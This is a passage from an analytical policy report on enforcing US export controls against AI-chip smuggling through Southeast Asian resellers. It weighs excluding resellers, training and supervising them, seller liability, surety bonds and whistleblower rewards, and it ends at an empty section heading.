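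Excluding a type of company is more precise, if the seller can find out who really owns the buyer. The license requirement for companies with a Chinese parent has applied since November 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a buyer can use a nominee owner to hide its parent from a seller who relies on company registers.

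Excluding resellers by name does the least damage to other firms, but it is slow. BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026. Faisal, citing Reuters, notes that these were the first additions to the list since October 2025. The investigation had begun in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list in June. For the next 17 months, a server maker that checked the Entity List for Megaspeed's name would not have found it there.

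BIS did not have to find that any of the seven companies had diverted anything, let alone on purpose, so the delay did not come from a need to prove a crime. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes BIS's reason for the listing, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. BIS now requires a license to send them any item subject to the EAR and will presume that applications should be denied. Megaspeed maintains that it did "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

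A list of names also has to be accurate. BIS listed one of the seven, PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia, but it is an Indonesian subsidiary. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry responded that the company was neither Malaysian nor active in the country's data centers. The mistake probably matters little here, because software can match the name whatever the country, but it is odd given how long investigators had been watching the company.

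### What honest firms lose

The obvious objection to exclusion is that most of the buyers it affects have done nothing wrong. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and analysts expect closer scrutiny of AI chips to slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In November, The Business Times counted 117 approved data center projects there, of which 55 were operating. Many of the other 62 presumably still need to buy chips.

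The licensing burden also falls unevenly. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, expects a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore, where local operators need licenses and large American companies such as Amazon and Microsoft do not. If a Singaporean and an American company compete to host the same client, and only the Singaporean company has to wait for BIS before buying servers, the client has a good reason to choose the American one. The Singaporean company can lose the contract even if BIS eventually approves its application.

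Industry had said little in public by late November. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data center company Digital Realty, noted that it was "still an interim rule", according to Ang. Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have major effects across many industries and suggests that companies consider raising their concerns with BIS, which is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

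One reply is that a license requirement is not a ban. An honest operator can apply, name its end user and get its chips, and a smuggler will find that harder to do. The strength of this reply depends on how quickly BIS processes applications and how often it approves them. In early December, the rule had been in force for barely two weeks, which was too short a time to judge either.

This objection is weaker against Grunewald's version, at least for end users. A university can still rent computing power from an authorized importer. The main loser is the reseller, whose business is passing hardware along, and a country's AI researchers can manage without resellers more easily than without chips. But a hospital that can't let patient data leave its premises needs its own machines, and customers might pay more with only a few authorized importers than they did when anyone could sell them a server.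 A generous exemption for small orders would help the hospital, but it would also help smugglers who split their orders.

Excluding resellers therefore does less harm than excluding their customers, but the November rule also excludes many of those customers. BIS could reduce the harm by approving reliable local operators in advance. Singapore appears to want something like this. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that Singapore's ministries say they are exploring with the US authorities how to arrange "trusted access" for Singapore companies.

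### New companies and new routes

Critics also say that exclusion merely moves the smuggling elsewhere. This objection is very strong against the Entity List, because registering a company costs little and takes days, while listing Megaspeed took about two years. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS had to name Megaspeed's subsidiaries one by one, and the listing does not cover any that BIS missed or any founded later.

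A list of approved buyers avoids this weakness. The Entity List lets a new company buy chips until BIS notices it, whereas Grunewald's system requires authorization before a new company can buy in quantity. A smuggler who founds a hundred companies under that system can place only a hundred small orders. This is probably the best argument for exclusion, but it supports only excluding buyers by default, not lengthening the blacklist.

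Country rules fall somewhere in between. A smuggler who used to name a customer in Malaysia can instead name one in a country without a license requirement, and the server maker must again rely on what its distributor says. BIS can add that country too, but each addition comes after somebody has found the new route and subjects another country's honest buyers to licensing. If BIS kept adding countries, it would end up with something close to the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system, which it abolished in the same document.

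Even so, a network that loses its route through Malaysia has to find and trust new forwarders and new people to pose as customers. Smuggling then becomes slower and more expensive, so it supplies fewer chips even if it never stops. The premium that Chinese buyers pay for smuggled chips would be a better measure of this effect than the number of shell companies that BIS closes down.

### American buyers can divert too

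The criminal cases suggest a weakness in the exclusion for American companies. ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor were both American companies. If either had bought servers for its own office in Malaysia, the exclusion would apparently have covered the sale. The alleged smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper also claimed to have customers in the United States. By exempting chips that go to American companies, BIS has given smugglers a new reason to make up American customers.

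The exclusion depends more on whether the government can reach resellers than on whether they are honest. Prosecutors can subpoena a Florida company's bank records and arrest its managers without asking another government for help. The managers therefore face a real risk of prison, which the small foreign reseller did not have to consider. The ALX and Janford defendants are facing charges partly because they operated within reach of American police.

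The reporting duty also helps, but only if BIS checks the reports. If a reseller reports that 40 servers went to a well-known American cloud company in Johor, BIS can ask that company whether it received them and should quickly expose a false claim. If the report names an unknown American company, BIS would find only a mailing address, and the servers may have left Malaysia by then. A license requirement would have made BIS check before the shipment. The reply seems good enough for large, established American firms, but it is much less convincing for a company registered in Delaware last month. BIS could close most of that gap by limiting the exclusion to American companies with a track record.

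### The governments of the excluded countries

So far, none of the four Southeast Asian governments has openly refused to cooperate. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was prepared for the rule and did not want to be a hub for moving American goods to China. Indonesia was asking its industry about the likely impact. Malaysia went furthest. Its investment authority will advise every data center operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies.

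Singapore's response was more guarded. Its ministries called the country a "trusted international business hub" and promised to protect legitimate companies' access to chips there. Garekar also reports a sharper complaint from the home affairs ministry, that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help Singapore's investigations despite repeated requests, especially the one involving Super Micro. From Singapore's point of view, the new restrictions fall on Singaporean firms even though an American server maker is part of the problem.

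Supporters of exclusion can point out that pressure seems to be working. BIS warned that it may impose import restrictions or further license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export control system. Eight days after the announcement, Malaysia was preparing its advice to data centers. Malaysia had other reasons to act, though. Its trade ministry had said on November 13, before BIS announced the rule, that it was working with customs officials to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips from the country.

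The objection from allied governments matters because the United States would still need their help after excluding risky resellers. Indonesian officials found the empty racks after the FBI asked for their help, and Singaporean officials joined American officials in inspecting Megaspeed in June 2025. A system of authorized importers would need many more such visits. A government that thinks Washington is steering its data center business to American companies may still do what the rule requires, but it has less reason to send its own police to help with inspections.

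## The case for keeping resellers and training them

People who would keep resellers in the trade argue that many breaches come from unclear rules and weak procedures, which training can improve. The local reseller also often knows best where the servers went, and governments need that information to decide which data center to send police to inspect. Supporters add that a supervised reseller is more useful to BIS than one that has lost its suppliers and has no reason to talk.

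### What a local seller can do

A hospital in Bangkok that wants one AI server is too small a customer for Nvidia and probably for a large distributor. It needs a seller that will quote a price in baht, deal with customs and send a technician when a power supply fails. Cutting off risky resellers leaves such buyers with fewer suppliers, and some may turn to the second-hand market, where sellers may keep no records.

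Local resellers can also check a customer more easily than anyone in California can. If a four-month-old company orders $3 million of servers for a data center across town, the reseller can drive over and see whether the building exists. A supervised reseller would record what it found and report the orders it refused. Those reports could be valuable because a smuggler turned away by one reseller can try another, and at the moment the second reseller and BIS may never hear about the first attempt.

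Keeping resellers in the trade also gives them something to lose. In the earlier example, an owner with $200,000 in the company would profit on average from a smuggler's $300,000 offer unless the chance of getting caught was above 60%. Suppose the company also earns $150,000 a year from honest chip sales, and the owner expects five more years of them but would lose them all if caught. The deal then stops being profitable on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds 24%. If the owner empties the company before BIS arrives, that threshold rises to 40%, but without the honest sales, the deal would be profitable even if the owner were certain to be caught.

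This works only if distributors also refuse to supply the owner's next company, and only for fairly small orders. A $50 million order at the same 10% premium would bring in $5 million, and the deal would pay unless the chance of getting caught exceeded 84%. A supervised reseller would therefore need a cap on its purchases. The calculation also suggests that vague threats of exclusion could backfire, since a reseller that expects to lose its supply next year has little legitimate business left to lose.

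### The confusion of May 2025 to May 2026

The best evidence that sellers can break the rules unintentionally comes from a license requirement that many may have thought BIS had suspended.

BIS originally put its 2023 license requirement for buyers with a Chinese headquarters or parent in section 744.23 of the EAR. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the more powerful chips into section 742.6, as part of a new worldwide license requirement. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that BIS promised to publish a formal repeal later, but BIS did not publish one for 18 months.

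Suppose a compliance officer at a server maker gets an order in September 2025 from the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The officer checks section 744.23 and finds that the license requirement for these chips is no longer there. It has moved to section 742.6, inside a rule that BIS has said it won't enforce. The officer concludes that the sale needs no license, so the company ships the servers and breaks the law.

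The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on May 31, 2026 that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout. It explained that its non-enforcement policy covered these chips only when they were not going to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that this guidance came right after a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO had found that BIS never completed the notices to Congress and to the head of the GAO that the non-enforcement policy required. BIS had therefore made a procedural error in the same policy that confused the sellers.

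Lawyers who advise exporters treat the confusion as real. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes uncertainty in the trade about whether BIS had suspended the older controls too. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* warns of inadvertent violations from "industry-wide confusion". Both firms have clients who would benefit from this account, but the section numbers support it.

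Even so, a careful seller had reason to hesitate. BIS published its red flags for AI chips on the same day it announced non-enforcement, and one of them was a customer whose parent's headquarters the seller couldn't determine. That warning suggests a Chinese parent still mattered. A seller could also have asked BIS. Some of the companies that shipped were probably confused, and others probably noticed the ambiguity and preferred not to resolve it, but nobody has published a count of either group.

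### The chips already sold

BIS said that, until further notice, "bona fide operators" of data centers who otherwise followed the rules could go on using, storing, servicing and disposing of the chips that had gone to Chinese-owned buyers in the meantime. It didn't define "bona fide operator." Baker McKenzie reads the permission as a limited exception to the ban on servicing items with knowledge of a violation.

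The reprieve does not mention the companies that sold the chips. BIS instead directed readers to its procedure for self-disclosure, which normally reduces a penalty. Greenberg Traurig thinks this may mean the agency expects exporters to review their past sales. An honest seller could therefore face a fine while its customer keeps the servers.

Critics thought BIS had been too lenient. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that BIS may have let American firms sell an "untold number" of high-end chips to Chinese companies for over a year. He wants BIS to start taking the chips away from those buyers and Congress to investigate how many there were. He also complains that the guidance didn't add a duty for chip producers to check that their orders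 weren't going to Chinese subsidiaries.

Burnham's evidence on scale is weak. He cites a surge in orders to Southeast Asia, but that region was building data centers quickly and would have ordered more chips anyway. His complaint about BIS is much stronger, since a single page of guidance in June 2025 would have settled the matter. But if BIS was mainly at fault, the case for excluding the resellers who were confused is also weaker, because the same confusion could mislead a server maker with its own lawyers.

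Unclear rules also weaken the case for training, which works only as well as the rules it covers. A course held in the summer of 2025 could have taught resellers to find a buyer's parent, but the instructor could not have said with confidence what to do if the parent was Chinese. Even after BIS issued guidance in May 2026, it still had to clarify a fairly basic point for companies that sell servers. *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), which BIS published on June 17, confirmed that the May guidance covered products containing the chips as well as the chips themselves, including some products with a different type of classification number.

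Something similar could happen with the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements in it "contestable", namely those about the legal status of data centers that already served Chinese companies. Data centers that were providing such companies with computing power above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

### What a reseller would need to learn

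Useful training for a reseller would follow an order from the first email to the filing cabinet.

It would start with **classification**. A reseller can normally get a product's classification number from the manufacturer, but its staff need to know what the number means and that putting a controlled chip in a server doesn't free it from control. More complicated questions should go to a specialist, and even specialists get them wrong. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, moved some assembly and testing to South Korea after BIS put a customer on the Entity List. According to Miller & Chevalier, its compliance staff then decided that the equipment counted as foreign-made by applying a test called "substantial transformation". Companies often use that test to work out a product's country of origin for import purposes, but it does not appear in the EAR. In February 2026,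 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the sales and the most the law allowed. (It had moved the work to avoid losing business with the listed customer, so the mistake was also a convenient one.)

The next step is to find the buyer's **ultimate parent**, which may be in another country even if the buyer has a Singapore address and a Singaporean director. Greenberg Traurig advises sellers to do this before shipment and to review how they take on new customers and deal with distributors. For a reseller, finding the parent means asking who owns the buyer, then who owns each owner up the chain, and checking the answers against company registers.

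Staff then have to recognize the red flags BIS has listed and know how to stop an order, a skill that gets less attention than it deserves. A salesperson who notices that a third party is paying for the servers may lose a commission by mentioning it, so the reseller needs someone else who can hold the order and whom the sales team can't overrule. The hold also has to cover entities associated with the customer. At Cadence, the legal team eventually linked the customer to the Chinese military university and worked to drop the account, but the company then exported to another associated entity, and BIS charged those exports as violations too.

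Finally, the EAR generally require companies to keep export **records** for five years. A reseller should keep its questions and the customer's answers along with the invoices, because an invoice shows where the goods were supposed to go but not whether anyone questioned the destination.

A salesperson could learn most of this in a day or two. Learning to handle the difficult cases takes much longer, which is a good reason to teach small resellers when to ask for help instead of how to resolve those cases themselves.

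### Who would teach and supervise them

BIS already does some of the teaching. It runs seminars, answers exporters' questions, gives formal rulings on classification and publishes voluntary guidelines for company compliance programs. The guidelines have eight elements: commitment from management, risk assessment, export authorization, recordkeeping, training, audits, handling violations, and a written program that the company keeps up to date.

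However, from the start of 2025 through mid-2026, BIS's public engagement declined and its processing of license applications slowed. Miller & Chevalier attribute this partly to staff turnover and the long government shutdown. So BIS was explaining less when sellers most needed an explanation. Its new money is mostly going to enforcement. Congress gave BIS an extra $44 million for that purpose in fiscal 2026, and the agency has asked for $215 million more for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. Some of the new overseas officers could train resellers as well as investigate them, but training isn't the main reason for hiring them.

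BIS expects companies to meet a high standard. In June 2026, it fined the German engineering company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that went to the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates. A 2020 rule had made these German products subject to American licensing because of the equipment and components in the factories that produced them. BIS said Bosch's small US export controls team lacked the expertise or resources to deal with the new rule, and that this contributed directly to the violations. If a company of Bosch's size couldn't keep up, a reseller with six employees in Kuala Lumpur has little chance of doing so without help.

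Distributors are better placed to help because they already have contracts with the resellers and can stop supplying one without going to court. Their standard terms commonly require resellers to follow American export law, and distributors may ask for a signed statement of who will use controlled hardware and for what. But smugglers will sign false statements, so to supervise resellers properly, a distributor would also have to require training, limit the size of orders from new resellers, and have someone inspect a sample of resellers' records.

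Resellers will resist that last condition because they want to protect their customer lists. An outside auditor could solve this by checking the records and telling the distributor only whether the reseller passed. But distributors have little reason to pay for an auditor while the law doesn't hold them responsible for what a reseller does without their knowledge.

### Whether training reduces violations

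The evidence that training reduces export violations is thin. No good studies seem to compare trained sellers with similar untrained ones, and such a study would be hard to do with ordinary records because companies that train their staff probably differ in other ways from those that don't. Training may also lead a company to discover and report more of its own violations, which would make its record look worse even if its conduct improved.

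The Applied Materials and Bosch enforcement cases suggest that some violations happen because staff don't know the rules. But we can't tell from them what share of violations have this cause, or how many a training course would have prevented.

Evidence from other fields is only modestly encouraging. Reviews of workplace safety training have found good evidence that it changes behavior, but much weaker evidence that it reduces injuries. Training against phishing (fraudulent emails that trick people into giving away passwords) is probably a closer comparison, because someone is deliberately trying to fool the trained employee, as a front company does. In a large trial at the hospital system UC San Diego Health, trained staff fell for simulated attacks only slightly less often than untrained staff. This is a guess, but training might help resellers more, because they have more time to look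 into a $3 million order than a nurse has to look at an email.

BIS or a distributor could test fairly cheaply whether training works. It could train a randomly chosen half of a group of resellers, then have investigators pose as front companies and place orders with all of them. If the trained resellers asked for the ultimate parent and held suspicious orders much more often than the others, that would be evidence that the training helped. The test would also show which resellers were willing to ship when a customer openly hinted at China, though resellers might recognize the test orders once word got around.

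### Teaching people who already know

Even excellent training would do little to stop a reseller that diverts chips on purpose. The owner who takes the smuggler's $300,000 already understands the rules. A course might also teach him which documents auditors check and which kinds of customer arouse suspicion, and he could use that knowledge to give his front company a website and a plausible history.

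Super Micro reportedly puts its sales staff through weekly compliance drills. These may well help an honest salesperson spot a fake end user, but they are much less useful against the kind of scheme prosecutors allege at the company. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the company's own inspectors allegedly saw dummy servers in place of real ones, and that the accused include a co-founder, who has pleaded not guilty.

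Basic training seems unlikely to teach smugglers much they couldn't already learn about what to avoid. BIS publishes its red flags, and a network moving $160 million of chips can afford a lawyer to explain them. Trainers can explain the general checks without disclosing which records an auditor will sample or when.

Supporters reply more convincingly that training takes away the excuse of ignorance. Prosecutors would have a much easier case against the Kuala Lumpur reseller who believed that American rules didn't bind a Malaysian company if the owner had attended a course covering that point and signed the attendance sheet. Likewise, a salesperson who has studied the red flags and then ships to a four-month-old company with no website can less easily claim to have seen nothing unusual.

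This reply has two limits. A stronger case against the owner helps only if prosecutors can bring him to court, although a distributor can use the same evidence to stop supplying him. Training can also make an honest clerk's oversight look worse than it was, since trained people still miss things. If a certificate mainly serves as evidence against its holder, resellers will have a reason to avoid training. Training would therefore have to be a condition of buying chips, and BIS would have to give some credit to companies that trained their staff in good faith.

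### Nvidia's new compliance officer

Training a salesperson to stop an order is of little use if a manager can restart it, and the same problem exists at the top of the supply chain. Nvidia had no chief compliance officer when it published its annual statement to shareholders in May 2026. Estrada (2026) explains in *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* that senior executives instead managed the risks in their own areas, and that an existing board committee oversaw trade compliance.

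In June, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether that oversight was meaningful. A statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) lists prosecutions involving alleged diversion of Nvidia products, including a case over $510 million in servers. By November, with Megaspeed in the news, the administration was adding to the pressure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if Nvidia were a bank, its regulator would already be inside the company and many executives would be out. The comparison fits the case for keeping resellers rather well, because bank regulators can often fix a badly run bank without closing it, though they have inspectors and powers that BIS lacks.

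Nvidia's board created a committee on national security and export controls on November 17. It is to meet at least quarterly and work with independent experts. Nvidia also planned to appoint a chief compliance officer who would report through a committee, but on November 30 it said the officer would report to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board. A new chief security officer and a new vice president for global intelligence and national security will also report to Huang, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), a Reuters report.

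Huang had recently returned to the job while an independent panel was still investigating reports that foreign intelligence had targeted him. His relationship with a former Megaspeed executive helped draw attention to the company's exports, and he has said there is no evidence of chip diversion. A compliance officer who wanted to review the Megaspeed sales again would therefore be examining a matter that personally concerned the boss.

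Reporting to both the chief executive and the board is normal, the governance adviser Adrian Balfour told Reuters. He thinks what matters is "which reporting line carries the authority to hire, fire and determine compensation". If the board has that authority, the officer can block a large sale without risking the job, but if Huang has it, the officer's independence depends on him.

A small reseller can't solve this problem by reorganizing its staff, because its owner is likely to be the chief executive, the best salesperson and the compliance officer. The person with the power to stop an order therefore has to work outside the company.

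## The case for making sellers pay when chips are diverted

A distributor earns money on every order that goes through and usually owes nothing if the servers end up in China, so it has little financial reason to hire an outsider to stop suspicious orders from its resellers. Training its staff doesn't change this incentive. Some researchers would therefore make diversion expensive for the companies that sell the chips, to give them a reason to find out where the chips go.

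### Who knows and who can pay

A seller usually answers for what happens after a sale only if it had "knowledge" of the diversion. Knowledge fades with each resale, while the ability to pay a fine grows as you go back up the chain. For a $3 million order of servers that a front company sends to China, the position is roughly this:

| Company | What it typically knows about the final buyer | Is it liable for the diversion? | Could it pay a $6 million fine? |
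|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | Nothing, or a name | Only if it had knowledge | Yes |
| Distributor | A name and a signed statement | Only if it had knowledge | Yes |
| Reseller | It has dealt with the front company | Only if it had knowledge, unless it shipped the servers to China itself | Rarely |
| Front company | Everything | Yes | No |

The servers can reach Shenzhen even if every American sale in this chain is lawful. The five-country license requirement of November 2026 narrowed this gap, but the gap remains wherever a seller needs no license.

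Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that the law gives companies an incentive to do only the checks that keep them out of legal trouble. They add that BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine companies without evidence that they knew of a violation, even where it has the power to.

BIS does impose large penalties. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that penalties over semiconductor technology had totaled nearly $420 million in twelve months, including forfeitures. But most of that came from Applied Materials and Cadence, which had both dealt directly with the Chinese customer, so BIS did not have to show what they knew about a buyer several resales later.

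### When a violation pays

On average, a violation pays when

G > p × F

where G is the seller's gain, p is the chance of punishment and F is the penalty. The numbers below are invented for illustration, except for the maximum civil penalty of twice the transaction value.

A large server maker is usually deciding how thoroughly to check its resellers' customers. Suppose that:

- thorough checks would cost it $1 million a year;
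- they would lead it to refuse $20 million of orders that were really bound for China, which would have earned it $2 million in profit;
- if it fills those orders, BIS has a 25% chance of discovering the diversion;
- if BIS discovers it, there is a 10% chance that BIS can prove the server maker had knowledge.

The server maker gains $3 million by not checking. The maximum penalty is $40 million, but the company has only a 2.5% chance of paying it, so the expected penalty is $1 million. Not checking therefore leaves the company $2 million better off on average. If BIS did not have to prove knowledge, the expected penalty would be $10 million, far more than the company gains by not checking. A larger fine could also make checking worthwhile, but it would have to exceed six times the value of the orders.

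If the knowledge requirement stays, BIS would have to prove knowledge in more than 30% of the cases it discovered. The server maker has some control over how often BIS can do this, because asking fewer questions leaves less knowledge to prove. Deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowledge, but a company that never set up a procedure for asking has not clearly done so.

This calculation leaves out legal fees, any fall in the share price and the risk of losing supply from Nvidia, which may be why many large companies check more than the calculation alone would justify. A real company also can't know its chance of getting caught.

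Removing the knowledge requirement would change nothing for the small reseller in the earlier example, with $200,000 in the company and a smuggler's offer of an extra $300,000. It is already liable if it ships to China without a license, and it still couldn't lose more than it owns.

Prices suggest that smugglers have not been very worried about the risk. According to news reports that Grunewald and Fist reviewed, smuggled chips in 2024 were not substantially more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States, and buyers waited weeks rather than months for them. If the risk had been high, smugglers would presumably have charged more for taking it. But because their margins are thin, a fairly modest expected loss could make many of these deals unattractive.

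### Checking the customer's customer

The most direct way to close the gap is to require sellers to check buyers beyond their immediate customers. Before shipping, a server maker would have to get the end user's name and address, and check independently that the user had a use for the servers and a place to put them. Its contract with the distributor would require the same checks on every later sale. After delivery, someone would confirm that the servers had arrived, and each company would keep records of what it had asked and learned.

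Grunewald and Fist recommend that chip companies and distributors do much of this voluntarily, including imposing similar requirements on the distributors they sell to and reporting their measures to BIS. If it were compulsory, skipping a check would be a violation even if no one diverted the servers. BIS could then look for violations in a server maker's files in California instead of searching for servers in Shenzhen. That should make punishment much more likely, and BIS would not have to prove what anyone knew about the final buyer.

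BIS already demands something similar for some sales to China itself. Its January 2026 rule on case-by-case licensing requires the exporter to certify a list of conditions and the recipient to demonstrate a compliance framework, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Morrison Foerster counts screening of buyers and customers among the requirements and thinks they may indicate what the government will want in future. Oddly, a seller must vouch for an approved Chinese buyer of an older chip, but may know nothing about who ends up with a newer one that it sells through a reseller in a country with no license requirement.

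Suppliers can also impose conditions when they want to. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its software to verify where their chips are. It will also continue to visit customers after shipment. Small customers have little bargaining power against a supplier whose products they can't easily replace.

Congress may soon make part of this compulsory. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the annual defense bill House Republicans released on December 8 includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The government would still have to enforce such requirements. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member has called on the government to enforce an existing Biden-era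 rule on chipmakers' due diligence.

BIS might not need a new rule if it won more "high probability" cases, and Hughes Hubbard thinks the agency's recent guidance lays the groundwork for them. The server maker's 10% in the example above would then rise. But a seller three steps from the end user may see no warning signs unless the law requires it to look for them.

### A bond the reseller can lose

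Compulsory checks do little about a reseller that can't pay its fines. Onni Aarne, who with Grunewald recommended paid private auditors in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, has also proposed surety bonds for chips. A surety is a company, usually an insurer, that promises to pay the government a set sum if its client fails to meet an obligation. After paying, it tries to recover the money from the client. American importers already post bonds with customs to guarantee that they will pay their duties.

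A bond on chips would oblige the reseller to account for them. The reseller would post the bond before receiving the servers, and the surety would pay BIS if nobody could later show where they were. BIS would not have to prove knowledge or ask a Malaysian court to collect a fine.

The surety's promise alone does not deter the reseller, because the surety bears the loss if it pays and then finds that the reseller has no assets left. The surety will therefore investigate clients before signing and ask small or new ones for collateral, such as cash or a mortgage on the owner's house. The owner can't withdraw that collateral before BIS acts.

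Suppose the surety holds $375,000 in collateral for the $3 million order, and regular checks have an 80% chance of finding that the servers are gone. The owner's expected loss is then $300,000, the same amount the smuggler offered. On average, even an owner who has emptied the company would gain nothing from the deal, and would lose money if the collateral were slightly higher.

The collateral has to be larger if the checks are worse:

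| Chance of finding that the servers are gone | Collateral at which the $300,000 offer stops paying |
|---|---|
| 80% | $375,000 (12.5% of the order) |
| 50% | $600,000 (20%) |
| 25% | $1.2 million (40%) |
| 10% | $3 million (100%) |

An owner with only $200,000 can't post a $375,000 bond. With the best checks in the table, $200,000 would cover the bond on a $1.6 million order. The bond therefore limits how much a small reseller can buy without requiring BIS to judge whether the owner is honest.

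The bond would cost honest resellers money too. Tying up $375,000 for five years at 8% interest would cost $150,000, the reseller's entire profit on the order at a 5% margin. BIS could release the reseller's bond once the end user had installed the servers and taken over the obligation, but the end user would then need its own bond.

A determined buyer might also cover the reseller's loss. If a Chinese company offered the reseller an extra $375,000 to replace the collateral, the company would pay 12.5% more for its servers, and it might well accept that. The bond would then work as a tax on smuggling. BIS would still learn which reseller had lost which servers, and could cut the reseller off before its next order. But to stop buyers who care little about price, the bond would have to be much larger, and honest resellers would have to post the larger bond too.

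The collateral requirement depends on an accurate count of the chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, on-site inspections work but take a lot of labor, while video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, including with AI-generated footage. There is also no system yet for accrediting private auditors. BIS would need a rule for broken chips too, because a reseller could otherwise easily get its collateral back by writing chips off as scrap without handing them over.

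### Paying the people who know

Rewards for whistleblowers would raise the chance of punishment rather than its severity. Smuggling servers takes salespeople, warehouse staff and drivers, any of whom may notice what is happening. In a case that prosecutors unsealed in late 2025, an employee at an American logistics company spoke up, and the government placed an undercover agent in the warehouse to watch the unpacking. Huneke, quoted in Morgan Lewis' *China-Linked AI Chip Smuggling Network* (2025), credits the employee with making this possible.

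The model for paying whistleblowers comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Under a program Congress created in 2010, someone whose information leads to a large penalty receives 10% to 30% of it. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) gives the example of Merrill Lynch, which used billions of dollars of its customers' money in its own trading. After insiders reported it, Merrill paid $415 million in 2016, and the SEC later awarded three whistleblowers $83 million.

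By June 2025 the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion in whistleblower awards, which implies penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. Those figures may overstate what the program added, because the SEC might have discovered some of the violations anyway. Grunewald acknowledges that the program's effect on lawbreaking is understudied, but existing research suggests that it reduced fraud in financial reports and deterred insider trading.

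Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025 to create a whistleblower program for export controls. The Senate's text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fine that BIS collects. They would not have to be American citizens. They could report anonymously, although BIS could ask for their names before paying them. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. An employer that retaliated would have to give the employee the job back and pay double back pay. The fines would go into a fund that paid for the awards and for running the program.

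The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 43 to 1 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), an announcement from Senator Mark Warner's office. The bill then went to the House, which does not appear to have voted on it by early December. Shepardson and Freifeld do not name it among the three chip measures in the defense bill, though that bill is more than 4,000 pages long and could still contain it.

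Rewards would give insiders at large sellers a strong incentive to report violations. A whistleblower in the Applied Materials case could have received between $25 million and $76 million. Insiders can also supply evidence of what a company's staff knew, which is what BIS most often lacks. If rewards raised the chance of proving knowledge in the server maker example from 10% to 40%, the expected penalty would rise from $1 million to $4 million. Thorough checks would then be the cheaper choice, and BIS would not have to punish sellers that were honestly deceived.

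The program would work much less well for small foreign resellers, a limit that Grunewald finds the hardest to assess. A clerk in Kuala Lumpur who reported the $3 million order would get a share of what BIS collected, which would be at most $150,000 if the company held $500,000 and nothing if it had no assets. A US court order to reinstate the clerk would also be hard to enforce in Malaysia. Bonds would help by giving BIS money to share, but the Senate text bases awards only on fines, so Congress would have to add forfeited bonds.

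Employers worry that rewards will tempt staff to exaggerate, or to go to the government without telling the company. The bill requires whistleblowers seeking an award to submit their information under penalty of perjury, and BIS could bar people who repeatedly file reports that aren't credible. Compliance staff would generally have to report internally and wait 120 days before claiming an award.

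The bill does less to encourage other employees to report internally. The SEC can reward someone who raised a concern inside the company even if the company then reported itself. The Senate text has no such provision and covers only information that BIS doesn't have from another source. A salesperson who tells the boss first could lose the award if the company contacts BIS the next day. Congress could fix this by copying the SEC's rule.

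BIS would also have to investigate the tips. When Grunewald wrote in June 2025, a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The fund would help eventually, but BIS would have to start the program with its existing money. Its median annual penalty total since 1996 is only about $13 million, adjusted for inflation.

### Sellers who could not have known

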